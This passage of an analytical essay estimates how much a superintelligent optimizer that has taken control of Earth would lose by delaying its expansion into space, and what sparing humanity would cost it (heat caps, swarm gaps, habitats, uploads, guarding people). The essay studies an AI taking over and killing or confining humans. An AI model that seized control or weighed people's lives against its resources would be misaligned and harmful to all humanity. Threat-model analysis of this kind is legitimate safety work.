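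R = e^(dAρ)

For the most distant galaxies, about 31 probes must be launched for one to arrive on average, which the paper rounds up to 40. The paper describes 40 as a guarantee, but if each probe has a 1 in 31 chance of arriving, about a quarter of the farthest galaxies would receive none. A 99 percent chance of reaching each one would take about 140 probes per galaxy. Nearer galaxies need fewer, and successful probes could later settle the galaxies that the first wave missed.

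Ten times as much dust would be a much bigger problem, raising R to about 7 × 10¹⁴. The probe's shape matters just as much. The calculation assumes that the probe exposes only one square centimetre to the dust, but a 15-tonne probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long at the density of water. A probe that exposed a square metre would meet roughly 3,000 dangerous grains on the longest flights at 80 percent of light speed. A large rocket could survive harder impacts than a 30-gram machine, but without shields, the allowance of two fusion probes per galaxy looks far too low.

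Gas is also a hazard. Semyonov (2020) explains in *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* that, at these speeds, thin gas strikes the front of the craft as intense radiation. Olson notes in *Capturing the cosmos* that conditions are much milder between galaxies than between stars, but the journey lasts far longer. Even in regions with a tenth of the universe's average gas density, an unshielded probe flying to the limit at 99 percent of light speed would absorb more than a million times the dose that the hardiest bacteria on Church's list can survive. The replicator would need a thick shield, a magnetic field to deflect the particles, or constant repair.

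A probe leaving the Milky Way would wear heavily in a short time. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, studied gram-scale craft flying to the nearest star at 20 percent of light speed. Single grains large enough to destroy such a craft are extremely rare, but small ones would wear away about half a millimetre of its surface as it swept through 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre. The shortest way out of the galaxy crosses roughly 300 times as much gas. By simple scaling, that would remove about 17 centimetres at the same speed and several metres at 80 percent of light speed. A thin probe could carry that much shielding, but the shielding would weigh many times more than a 30-gram replicator. Routes along the galaxy's disc would cause far more wear.

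For this reason, Armstrong and Sandberg think it may be impossible to launch directly from the Sun. They suggest using a few staging points several thousand light-years outside the galaxy. This would add perhaps ten or twenty thousand years, but the solar system would have to supply only enough probes to reach those points, and industry there could build the rest. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* proposes launching the first wave directly from the Sun and accepting heavy losses, possibly with lasers clearing a path through the dust.

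### Kipping's model of expanding waves

Armstrong and Sandberg wrote their paper about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens if intelligent life is common. They count 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth by now. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) asks what would happen if civilizations across the universe occasionally started such expansions.

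His model has three inputs: how often expansions begin, how fast they spread, and the earliest time they can start. If X is the average number of starting points whose waves could have reached a given galaxy, the share of galaxies already taken over is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

If one galaxy in a million had ever launched a wave of probes at 10 percent of light speed, half the universe would be full by now, assuming launches could begin as early as 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Filling 99.9 percent of the universe instead of half takes only ten times as many launches. Kipping told Universe Today that he had expected cosmic expansion to keep most galaxies isolated from such slow waves.

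This strengthens the case for slow probes. Kipping's waves hold a constant speed, as they roughly would if probes stopped at each galaxy, built new launchers and set off again, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way and gradually slow down. If the stops were short, probes relaunched at 50 percent of light speed could reach about seven times as many galaxies as probes launched once at that speed, and probes relaunched at 10 percent could still reach several million. An optimizer that never mastered fusion or antimatter rockets would therefore lose fewer galaxies than the first table suggests.

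The model assumes, rather than shows, that the probes would work. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive the journey and keep copying itself accurately. If none could, that would be enough to explain the empty sky. Otherwise, civilizations that launch waves of probes must be extraordinarily rare, or we live in one of the places they haven't reached.

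Kipping takes the last possibility seriously because nobody would be around to ask the question in a region that a wave had already transformed. One way of reasoning about this gives more weight to universes with more observers, and in his model it favours a universe about 63 percent full. He calls the argument rough, and people who study such reasoning disagree about the rules. If it is even partly right, the galaxy counts in the table are too high, because they assume that nobody else got there first.

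Competition would also make speed more valuable than an early start. Olson gives the example of two rival groups whose probes travel at 50 and 51 percent of light speed. The faster probes reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years ahead, so launching a few centuries earlier wouldn't help the slower group.

### What the first wave needs from the solar system

If 30-gram replicators work, the whole fusion fleet would weigh 23 billion tonnes, about as much as an asteroid 2.5 kilometres across. Its deuterium and helium-3 fuel would most likely have to come from a giant planet, because Earth has plenty of deuterium but very little helium-3.

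Launching the probes over ten years would use about 1/14,000 of the Sun's output. The swarm would have that much power four or five years before the lifting ended, according to the delay equation for Mercury, when the machines had removed only 1 or 2 percent of the planet. A swarm that size, spread evenly around the Sun, would dim Earth's sunlight by less than 0.01 percent. The launcher would take more material, but Armstrong and Sandberg don't estimate how much.

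The optimizer could send a few probes even sooner. Launching one 15-tonne fusion probe takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, or roughly three years of the world's present energy use. If that probe reached another star and copied itself there, the expansion would no longer depend on anything in the solar system.

Heavy replicators with fusion rockets would need far more material, but they still wouldn't give an optimizer much reason to dismantle Earth. A fleet carrying 500-tonne replicators would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury, and nearly all of that would be fuel. Earth's oceans contain only about one three-thousandth of the deuterium the fleet would need, so the builders would have to go to the giant planets anyway.

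## What a year of delay costs

An optimizer that launched its probes a year late could reach about three fewer galaxies, which together contain billions of stars. That loss can look enormous in absolute terms or negligible as a fraction, since it is about one in 5 billion of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.

### Why a later start reaches less far

The expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies away from us, is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute this to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy never changes, and distances between galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

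The effect on travel is easiest to see on a map of the universe as it is today. Galaxies stay roughly still on this map, and the expansion slows down anything that travels between them. Let a be the size of space compared with its size now. When a reaches 2, about 11 billion years from now, light will take two years to cross one light-year on the map. A signal that leaves at time t₀ can therefore never get farther than

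R = ∫ c dt / a(t), summed from t₀ into the infinite future

This sum is finite because a grows so quickly. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives R as 16.5 billion light-years for a signal that leaves today. The sphere inside that radius, called the reachable universe, contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies that astronomers can observe in principle, because light from much more distant regions set out when the universe was young and small.

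A signal that leaves a year later loses the distance it would have covered in that year. Since a is 1 today, that distance is one light-year on the map, so R shrinks by one light-year a year. The rate will fall as space expands, to half a light-year a year when a reaches 2.

The Milky Way belongs to a group of 55 galaxies that gravity holds together against the expansion of the universe, so these will always be within reach. Everything else will be out of reach in about 150 billion years.

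### One part in five billion

The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a small change in the radius changes the volume by three times as large a share. The yearly loss is

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord puts the number of galaxies in the sphere at about 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion, and the number lost each year at about three. Three out of 17.5 billion is nearly the same share, as it should be, although the 3 in the formula comes from the cube and has nothing to do with the three galaxies. His total is a few times larger than Armstrong and Sandberg's, who counted only bright galaxies. The share lost doesn't depend on the count.

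In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the loss from a year's delay at "about one part in five billion" and argues that this relative figure is the one that matters, though he admits that losing entire galaxies every year might seem to call for "a desperate rush".

For delays of up to tens of millions of years, the share of reachable galaxies lost is nearly proportional to the length of the delay. A delay of about 50 million years puts 1 percent of them out of reach. A delay of a billion years puts about 17 percent out of reach by the formula for R (Ord rounds this to 20), and a delay of 10 billion years about 80 percent.

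A year's delay puts the farthest reachable galaxies out of reach. Even light would take almost forever to get to them, and many of their stars would have burned out by then, so an optimizer might not want them. Excluding them by setting a deadline changes the result very little. If only galaxies reached in the next 30 billion years counted, the radius would be about 13.6 billion light-years, and a year's delay would put one part in 4.5 billion of those galaxies out of reach.

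### Slower probes

Probes that relaunch often enough to keep a steady fraction of light speed can travel that fraction of R. At 10 percent of light speed, they can reach about 20 million galaxies, a thousandth as many as light can. A year's delay puts a three-hundredth of a galaxy out of their reach, which is the same share of the total as for light. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2 percent of light speed, below which the local arrangement of galaxies starts to matter.

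Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes lose nearly the same share. In the same cosmological model, they lose between one part in 5 billion and one part in 6 billion to a year's delay, for launch speeds between 50 and 99 percent of light speed.

Speed matters far more than the launch date. Raising the steady speed of a wave of probes from 80 to 81 percent of light speed adds almost 4 percent to the number of reachable galaxies, enough to make up for 200 million years of delay. Ord also argues that improving the chance of a successful launch, or the use made of each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion would make up for a year's delay.

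### Starlight that nobody collects

Delay also wastes energy in the galaxies that stay within reach, because their stars keep burning until somebody arrives to collect the light. Ord estimates that the stars in the reachable universe together give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. That is 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year, produced by fusing about 2 × 10³⁹ kg of hydrogen.

Whether this is a large share depends on what energy the optimizer can use. Ord's figures for the region's total mass and the fraction of it in stars imply about 3 × 10⁵⁰ kg of stars, of which roughly 2 × 10⁵⁰ kg is hydrogen. The table compares a year of starlight with four possible stocks of energy.

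| What the optimizer can use | Share lost in a year |
|---|---|
| Only the light that stars would give off by themselves | at least 1 in 20 billion |
| All the hydrogen in stars, as fusion fuel | 1 in 100 billion |
| The hydrogen as fuel, then the leftover matter dropped into black holes | 1 in a trillion |
| The entire mass of the stars, converted to energy | 1 in 20 trillion |

The first row uses Ord's estimate that stars will turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off much more, about 5.7 percent of its mass, because it heats up and glows on the way in. Nobody knows how to build a power station on this principle, but if an optimizer managed it, the lost starlight would be small compared with the energy it could collect. All four shares are rough. Ord's separate count of at least 10²¹ stars implies three times as much mass, which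 would reduce the last three shares to a third of their listed values.

The expansion of space also stretches the delay. Two signals that leave a year apart reach the typical galaxy about five years apart, so a year's delay at launch can waste several years of starlight there. The stars will be dimmer on average by then, which offsets part of this loss.

Even in the first row, the loss of starlight is probably smaller than the loss of galaxies. Together they come to a little more than one part in 5 billion a year.

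### Bostrom's astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, described the cost of delay in a way that makes it sound overwhelming. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and asked how many people could live there. It has about 10¹³ stars. If a computer built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain took 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support

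10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at once. With lives of a century each, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second in his rounding.

Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological people, for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. If 10 billion people lived around each star, the loss would still be more than 10 trillion lives per second of delay. Bostrom also quotes a much higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, 10⁴⁶ lives per century of delay, but sets it aside because it assumes that people could use all the wasted energy.

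Bostrom's enormous numbers and Ord's tiny fractions describe the same delay. Suppose the supercluster could support its 10³⁸ people for 10 billion years. It would hold 10⁴⁶ lives over that time, and a year's delay would lose 10³⁶ of them, which is a huge number but only one in 10 billion of the total.

The next table compares the two descriptions. Its last column covers only Bostrom's supercluster, while the others cover the whole reachable universe.

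| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of reachable galaxies | Share of stellar hydrogen burned | Simulated lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | less than 0.01 | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 40 trillion | 3 × 10³³ |
| A month | 0.25 | 1 in 66 billion | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 8 × 10³⁴ |
| A year | 3 | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 10³⁶ |
| A century | 300 | 1 in 55 million | 1 in a billion | 10³⁸ |
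| A million years | 3 million | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁴² |

The galaxy counts for the shortest delays are averages. Gravity binds many galaxies into groups, which go out of reach together.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should care much more about whether the expansion happens than about when. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he reckons that cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate, it would be worth a delay of about 50 million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, many later writers use Bostrom's phrase to mean what is lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly, rather than by starting late.

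His conclusion depends on what people value. It holds for anyone who counts each life fully, regardless of how many others there are or when it is lived, and it still holds if both conditions are relaxed somewhat. It changes for people who care mainly about those already alive. They have a reason to want fast progress, because advanced technology might arrive in time to save those people from dying of old age, but they have to weigh that against the risk of catastrophe.

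Measuring the loss from delay as a share of the future works well when we compare it with something that also affects the whole future, such as risk or probe speed. It is less helpful when we compare it with something of fixed size, such as the roughly 8 billion people alive today. At Bostrom's rate for simulated lives, delay loses that many potential people in the supercluster in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. An agent that simply added up lives, and gave possible ones the same weight as existing ones, would therefore count a year's delay as far worse than the death of everyone alive, even though the year loses only one part in 5 billion of the future.

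### If dark energy is weakening

Ord's figures assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent measurements have put this in some doubt. The quantity in question is w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A constant dark energy has w = −1. Astronomers test for change by fitting the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where w₀ is the value today and wₐ describes how it has been changing.

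The strongest hints that dark energy is changing come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, and DESI uses it as a ruler to measure how fast space was expanding at different times. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) combines DESI's data with supernovae and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and finds w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.65, which means dark energy is now weakening. This fits the combined data better than a constant does, at 3.2σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result this strong about once in 700 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery.

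The evidence that dark energy changes over time has weakened since 2025. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) describes a recalibration of one important set of supernovae, which cut the significance from 4.2σ to 3.2σ and left odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. The newest DESI measurement, which uses hydrogen gas whose light took about 11 billion years to reach us, also moved the result slightly towards constant dark energy. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the largest collection of supernovae so far and get 3.3σ, but they find only a weak preference for changing dark energy with a Bayesian test, which penalizes the more flexible model for its extra parameters.

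Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret this. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh calls herself "very convinced", while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, don't quite fit the standard model either.

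The table gives rough estimates of what different kinds of dark energy would do to the cost of delay.

| Dark energy in the future | Reachable radius (billion light-years) | Share of galaxies lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows stronger, w = −1.1 | 14 | 1 in 4.8 billion |
| Stays constant, w = −1 | 16.5 | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| Stays at DESI's present value, w = −0.82 | 23 | 1 in 7.6 billion |
| Keeps weakening as in the DESI fit | no limit | none |

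In the last row, the expansion would stop accelerating in about 9 billion years, and a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy. Delay would then lose time and starlight but put no galaxy out of reach. That row extrapolates the formula far beyond its purpose, because astronomers chose it to describe the past and have no theory that predicts it will hold in the future.

If w stayed below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms in a Big Rip. At w = −1.1, this is more than 100 billion years away. Schilling mentions the opposite possibility, in which gravity takes over and the universe collapses. Either ending would limit the time an optimizer had, but if the end were tens of billions of years away, a one-year delay would still be a very small loss. If the present evidence holds up, a year of delay loses even less.

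### Rival civilizations

Other civilizations could claim galaxies before the optimizer's probes arrive. Bostrom limits his estimate to one supercluster partly because the larger the region, the more likely it is that someone else will have settled part of it first. Ord calculates that a civilization setting out now from up to 33 billion light-years away could meet one setting out from Earth.

Rivals would change the cost of delay in a way that is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose they surround the optimizer and all of them expand at nearly the speed of light. The border between two neighbours lies where their probes arrive at the same moment. If the optimizer starts a year late, its probes and its neighbour's split the difference, and the border moves half a light-year towards the optimizer. For a territory of radius r light-years, the share lost is therefore about

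3 × ½ / r

If rivals limit the optimizer to half the radius it could otherwise reach, the loss from a year of delay is one part in 5.5 billion, the same as without rivals. If they limit it to a tenth of the radius, the loss rises to one part in 1.1 billion. Even if they limit it to 100 million light-years, the loss rises only to about one part in 70 million. In all these cases the optimizer would lose fewer than three galaxies per year of delay, because it would have far fewer to begin with.

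The calculation doesn't apply if there is a competitor in the same solar system, who might take everything by moving first. The section on whether an AI would pay a small price covers competition between AIs.

Astronomers would find it hard to tell how close the rivals were. Because light takes time to travel, a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth when they could first see it. At close to light speed, it would arrive almost as soon as it became visible. Ord adds that a civilization could stay hidden until it arrived by putting off conspicuous activity, such as enclosing stars. An optimizer might hurry as a precaution, but a year's head start would gain it little against rivals millions of light-years away.

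### Waiting for a colder universe

One line of argument implies that an optimizer should put off most of its activity for hundreds of billions of years. When a computer erases a bit of information, it has to give off at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of its surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This is Landauer's principle. Space is now at 2.7 K, which makes the minimum about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. As the universe expands it cools, and the same store of energy can pay for more erasures.

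In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković built on this by proposing that advanced civilizations might gather resources early and then lie dormant until the universe was colder, which would also explain why nobody has seen them. They called this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer. By Ord's figures, space will be a trillion times colder in 500 billion years. After about 1.4 trillion years it will stop cooling at around 10⁻³⁰ K, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation. A civilization that waited until then could in principle do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy.

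Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument tacitly assumes a computer can put its waste disorder only into the cold background of space. But the universe today is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer can pass its unwanted bits on to that matter, using up one bit of order for each bit it erases. That ratio doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so waiting doesn't improve it. On this view, the stock of order in the universe limits computing, and a civilization can use that stock at any time.

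The reply seems to remove the main reason for waiting, at least while such matter lasts. The original idea may also be impractical. Ord points out that nobody knows whether hardware could work reliably at anything like 10⁻³⁰ K, and each computer would have to run extremely slowly to avoid warming itself.

Even if Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković were right, an optimizer would have no reason to delay its launch. Uncollected matter would still move out of reach, and stars would still burn fuel that the optimizer could have saved for the cold era. It would want to send probes early, gather what it could and put off only the computing. It would then lose nothing by waiting to use the resources it already held, and might even gain.

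## What each way of sparing Earth would cost

An optimizer that spared Earth could lose matter, sunlight and time, and the lost time would nearly always be the largest loss. Earth holds so little of the matter in the reachable universe that giving it up permanently would lose the optimizer about as much as starting its expansion a billionth of a second late. A year's delay would lose it about 30 million billion times as much.

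### Earth as a share of what?

Whether Earth is a meaningful share of the optimizer's resources depends on what else it can reach. Ord suggests that growing civilizations have natural stopping points, because using up most of a planet, star or galaxy seems much easier than moving on to the next level. The table compares Earth with the total at each level. The power figures are Ord's, and the Milky Way star count of 2.5 × 10¹¹ is from Armstrong and Sandberg.

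| What the optimizer can use | Earth's share of the matter | Share of the power that reaches Earth as sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | all | all |
| The four inner planets and the Sun's light | half | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| All the planets and the Sun's light | 0.2 percent | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| The planets and the Sun's own matter | 3 millionths | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| The stars of the Milky Way | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ |
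| The stars of the reachable universe | 1 in 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ |

The last row assumes 10²¹ stars averaging half the Sun's mass. Ord's range runs up to 10²³ stars, which would make Earth's share of the matter a hundred times smaller.

An optimizer that has just taken control of Earth is at the top of the table, with everything it has on one planet. If it expects to reach the bottom row, early losses matter mainly because they delay it. An optimizer that could never leave the solar system would stay in the middle rows. If it wanted heavy elements rather than hydrogen, Earth's mass would equal about 1/4,500 of the Sun's supply, which is small but not negligible.

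### The price of a smaller start

Suppose industry doubles every T years, and the optimizer gives up part of it and keeps a fraction f. To get back to where it would have been, it has to grow by a factor of 1/f, which takes

delay = T × log₂(1/f)

Keeping half causes a delay of one doubling time, and keeping a thousandth causes a delay of ten. The table converts these delays into shares of the reachable universe lost, at one part in 5.5 billion for each year of delay.

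| Doubling time | Delay if it keeps half | Share lost | Delay if it keeps a thousandth | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 10 months | 1 in 6.6 billion |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 10 years | 1 in 550 million |
| 5 years | 5 years | 1 in 1.1 billion | 50 years | 1 in 110 million |

Because growth is exponential, even a very large sacrifice causes little delay if it comes early. Giving up 99.9 percent of the base causes a delay of about ten doubling times, compared with one for giving up half.

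The formula assumes that the remaining base grows just as fast. A restriction that slowed growth would cause a longer delay, because it would lengthen every doubling. If each of the 44 doublings between today's energy use and the Sun's full output took 10 percent longer, the total delay would be 4.4 doubling times, about the same as from starting with a twentieth of the base.

### Capping industry on Earth

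An optimizer could keep waste heat from ruining Earth's climate by capping industry there at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, six doublings above today's level. Without a cap, industry could double about fifteen times before the optimizer's electronics overheated. The cap therefore gives up about nine doublings, leaving about 1/512 of the industry the optimizer could otherwise run on Earth.

How much delay the cap causes depends on when factories can work in space. Any optimizer that wants the Sun's full output must eventually move most of its industry off Earth, whether or not it spares people. If factories in space can double as fast as those on Earth by the time industry reaches the cap, the cap causes almost no delay. But suppose such factories become possible only when an unrestrained optimizer would have finished its fifteenth doubling. The restrained one would then start in space with 1/512 as much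 industry and be nine doubling times late. That is nine years if industry doubles every year, or nine months if it doubles every month.

A looser cap, at ten doublings, would reduce the nine to five, but it would allow 10 to 12 K of warming.

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He thought that people who expect AI to advance extremely quickly should say hours or days. By the formula, if industry doubles every year, a month's delay corresponds to losing only 6 percent of the base, so the move into space would have to be almost ready when industry reached the cap. If industry doubles every month, the optimizer could lose half its base and still be only a month late. A month is therefore plausible if industry grows very fast, but optimistic at the growth rates Binder calculated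 for present methods.

Christiano also put the total gain from killing everyone at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of an AI's resources. At the yearly rate of loss, an AI would lose the larger amount in five and a half years of delay and the smaller in two days.

### Leaving the planet whole

An optimizer could ruin Earth's surface and still leave the planet in place, so giving up the planet's mass is a separate sacrifice from preserving its surface. If the optimizer urgently needed all the rock in the inner solar system, giving up Earth would halve its supply and set it back by about one doubling time.

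This loss is close to an upper limit, because the optimizer could get material elsewhere. A lightweight swarm takes about 1 percent of Mercury, and Venus has four-fifths of Earth's mass and no inhabitants. Dismantling Earth would also probably take a century or more, and the first probes could leave long before that. Once they have gone, sparing Earth deprives the optimizer only of the planet's 6 × 10²⁴ kg.

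A project to lift the Sun's matter into space within 10,000 years is an exception, because its radiators and reactors could use more material than all the inner planets contain. Sparing Earth might delay that project, but it wouldn't delay the probes, so it would put no galaxies out of reach.

### Letting sunlight through

A swarm inside Earth's orbit would need a gap. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd² by the time it gets here, so Earth's share of the light is

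πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ / 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses this figure as the share of income a superintelligence would give up by leaving a hole for Earth.

The figure is right for the share of sunlight that Earth receives, but a hole covering that share of the swarm would be far too small, because light from the Sun's whole disc has to pass through it. In a swarm at Mercury's distance, a hole covering 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere would be about 5,000 km across. Only a tiny patch of the Sun would be visible from Earth through it, and Earth would get about 1/30,000 of its normal sunlight.

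Giving Earth full sunlight requires an opening about 860,000 km across, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's area. Nearly all the light that passes through it misses Earth. The optimizer could let that light escape, or catch most of it with a second layer of collectors close to Earth. The second layer would bring the loss back down towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The opening also has to follow Earth around the Sun. Collectors that can steer might move out of the way as they approach it, and thin, flat ones would only have to turn edge-on for a few hours. If the collectors can't do either, the optimizer has to leave a whole band of the sphere empty along Earth's path. With the Sun treated as a point, the band is as wide as Earth looks from the Sun and covers

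R/d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere, almost 100,000 times as much as a gap that moves. Allowing for the Sun's real width, the band at Mercury's distance covers 0.7 percent, although here too a second layer near Earth's orbit could recover most of the light.

An empty band would work for mirrors that hover on the pressure of sunlight. Collectors in ordinary orbits can't stay out of the band, because any orbit around the Sun that is tilted relative to Earth's crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per revolution. These collectors would have to turn edge-on as they crossed, or cross only when Earth was elsewhere in its orbit.

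The gap matters only once the swarm is nearly complete, because a partial swarm can put its collectors elsewhere. It therefore reduces the swarm's final size by a small share s, which delays completion by about 1.44 × s doubling times according to the delay formula. If industry doubles yearly, the delay is a fiftieth of a second for the smallest possible loss, ten minutes for the full opening at Mercury's distance, and between half an hour and four days for the empty band.

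### Keeping the swarm's heat away

A gap for sunlight could kill people if the optimizer did nothing else. Earth would then receive the waste heat of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, about 225 watts per square metre, on top of the 240 it absorbs from sunlight. By the same simple formula as for industrial heat, the average surface temperature would be

288 × (465/240)^(1/4) ≈ 340 K

or 67 °C. To keep the added warming below 1 K before feedbacks, the optimizer would have to stop about 99 percent of the swarm's heat from reaching Earth.

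The superintelligence could aim the heat away from Earth. A flat radiator gives off almost no heat edge-on, so radiators lying parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would send their heat above and below that plane. In a crowded swarm, though, much of that heat would strike other collectors, which would reradiate it.

A reflecting shade near Earth looks more dependable. It could sit about 1.5 million km from Earth, towards the Sun, with a central hole to let sunlight through. A swarm at Mercury's distance would spread 23 degrees to either side of the Sun in Earth's sky, so the shade would need to be about 1.3 million km across. An iron film weighing 8 grams per square metre could cover that area, but light pressure would push it out of place. At ten times that weight, the shade would have a mass of 10¹⁷ kg, or three ten-millionths of Mercury's. That is about 1/30,000 of the material in a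 lightweight swarm, and building it would delay industry that doubled yearly by less than half an hour.

Building outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would sacrifice much more. In the partial swarm Peters proposes, which warms Earth by less than 3 K, the panels cover only 22 percent of the sphere, pv magazine reports. Settling for 22 percent of a full swarm loses 2.2 doubling times. At one doubling a year, the share lost is one part in 2.5 billion, tens of thousands of times the loss from a moving gap and a shade.

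### Shelters and habitats

An optimizer might keep people alive and use the planet for something else. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. That is one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. The figure covers only the energy in people's food, not the light to grow it or the machinery to clean their air.

A higher estimate comes from *Terraforming the dwarf planet* (2020), a design for a cluster of rotating habitats in orbit around Ceres. Each pair of cylinders houses 56,700 people, with 2,000 square metres and 156 kilowatts of waste heat per person. Eight billion people living this way would need 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 1,500 times Yudkowsky's figure but less than a hundredth of the sunlight that now reaches Earth.

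Most of a habitat's mass is radiation shielding. The main design in a 1975 NASA study would house 10,000 people, according to the National Space Society page *Stanford Torus Space Settlement*. *Space Settlement* (2017) lists masses from the same study, and one shape needs 9.9 million tonnes of shielding but only 112,000 tonnes of structure and air. If that shape also held 10,000 people, each would need about 1,000 tonnes, of which about 11 would be structure and air and the rest plain rock.

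*Natural illumination solution for rotating space settlements* (2018) puts the shielding for a rotating settlement at about 10 tonnes per square metre of living space, and the mass of an Earth-like planet at a million times more per square metre. An optimizer that wanted to keep people but didn't care about Earth itself could house everyone using about a billionth of the planet's mass.

Each person would leave Earth in a cabin weighing a tonne, passenger included, which takes 660 megajoules per kilogram. Making the structure and air takes another 40 megajoules per kilogram of material, and bringing shielding from the Moon takes 2.8. Moving all 8 billion people would therefore take 3 × 10²² joules, or about fifty years of the world's present energy use. Industry that had grown through ten doublings would produce that much in 18 days. Giving everyone 2,000 square metres would take twenty times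 as much shielding and about nine months of that industry's output.

The optimizer could put people in shelters on Earth first and build the habitats later, when construction would take less time, because every doubling of industry halves it. Shelters would stay practical for a while as the planet warmed. Pumping a joule of heat out of a room at 300 K into surroundings at 400 K takes at least a third of a joule of work. Once the ground neared 2,000 K, the minimum would be nearly six joules, and few materials would still be usable.

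These calculations leave out the hardest part, keeping 8 billion people healthy in sealed rooms that nobody has tested for long. A careful optimizer might want years of trials first, and if the rest of its industry had to wait, each year of trials would set it back as much as any other year of delay.

### Uploaded minds

Uploading means scanning a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run it. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain. The densest storage they can reasonably imagine is a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom that stand for ones and zeros. It would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram, so everyone alive would fit into about 130 grams. Storing everyone in DNA, which is closer to existing technology, would take 7 kg.

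Running the minds takes more resources than storing them. With Bostrom's figures of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a brain and 10⁴² for a computer powered by a star, each person would need about 40 watts, and everyone together about 300 gigawatts. That is about one part in 70,000 of industry's power at the ten-doubling stage, and using it this way would delay growth by 11 minutes if industry doubles every year. If the optimizer stored people and ran them only later, even this delay would shrink to almost nothing.

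Scanning people could easily take more resources than running their minds. Neither figure includes inventing a scanner, building enough of them, or keeping people alive until their turn. Each day industry waited for the scanning to finish would forgo over a hundred times the resources needed to run the minds. Anyone who thinks an upload is not the same person would also say that this option spares nobody.

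### The prices together

A superintelligence that spared people might also need to watch them. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring everything they did. One reader replied that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's body. The reply is reasonable. Ten guards at 40 watts each would use four times as much power as the body, but guarding all 8 billion people this way would take only 3 × 10¹² watts, or about one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

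The table assumes that industry doubles every year. Keeping Earth much as it is now would require everything in the first four rows, except that only one of the two ways of providing sunlight would be needed.

| Way of sparing Earth | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the planet whole | a billionth of a second, or up to a year if the rock is needed at once | 1 in 2 × 10²⁶, or up to 1 in 5.5 billion |
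| Capping industry at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts | up to 9 years | up to 1 in 610 million |
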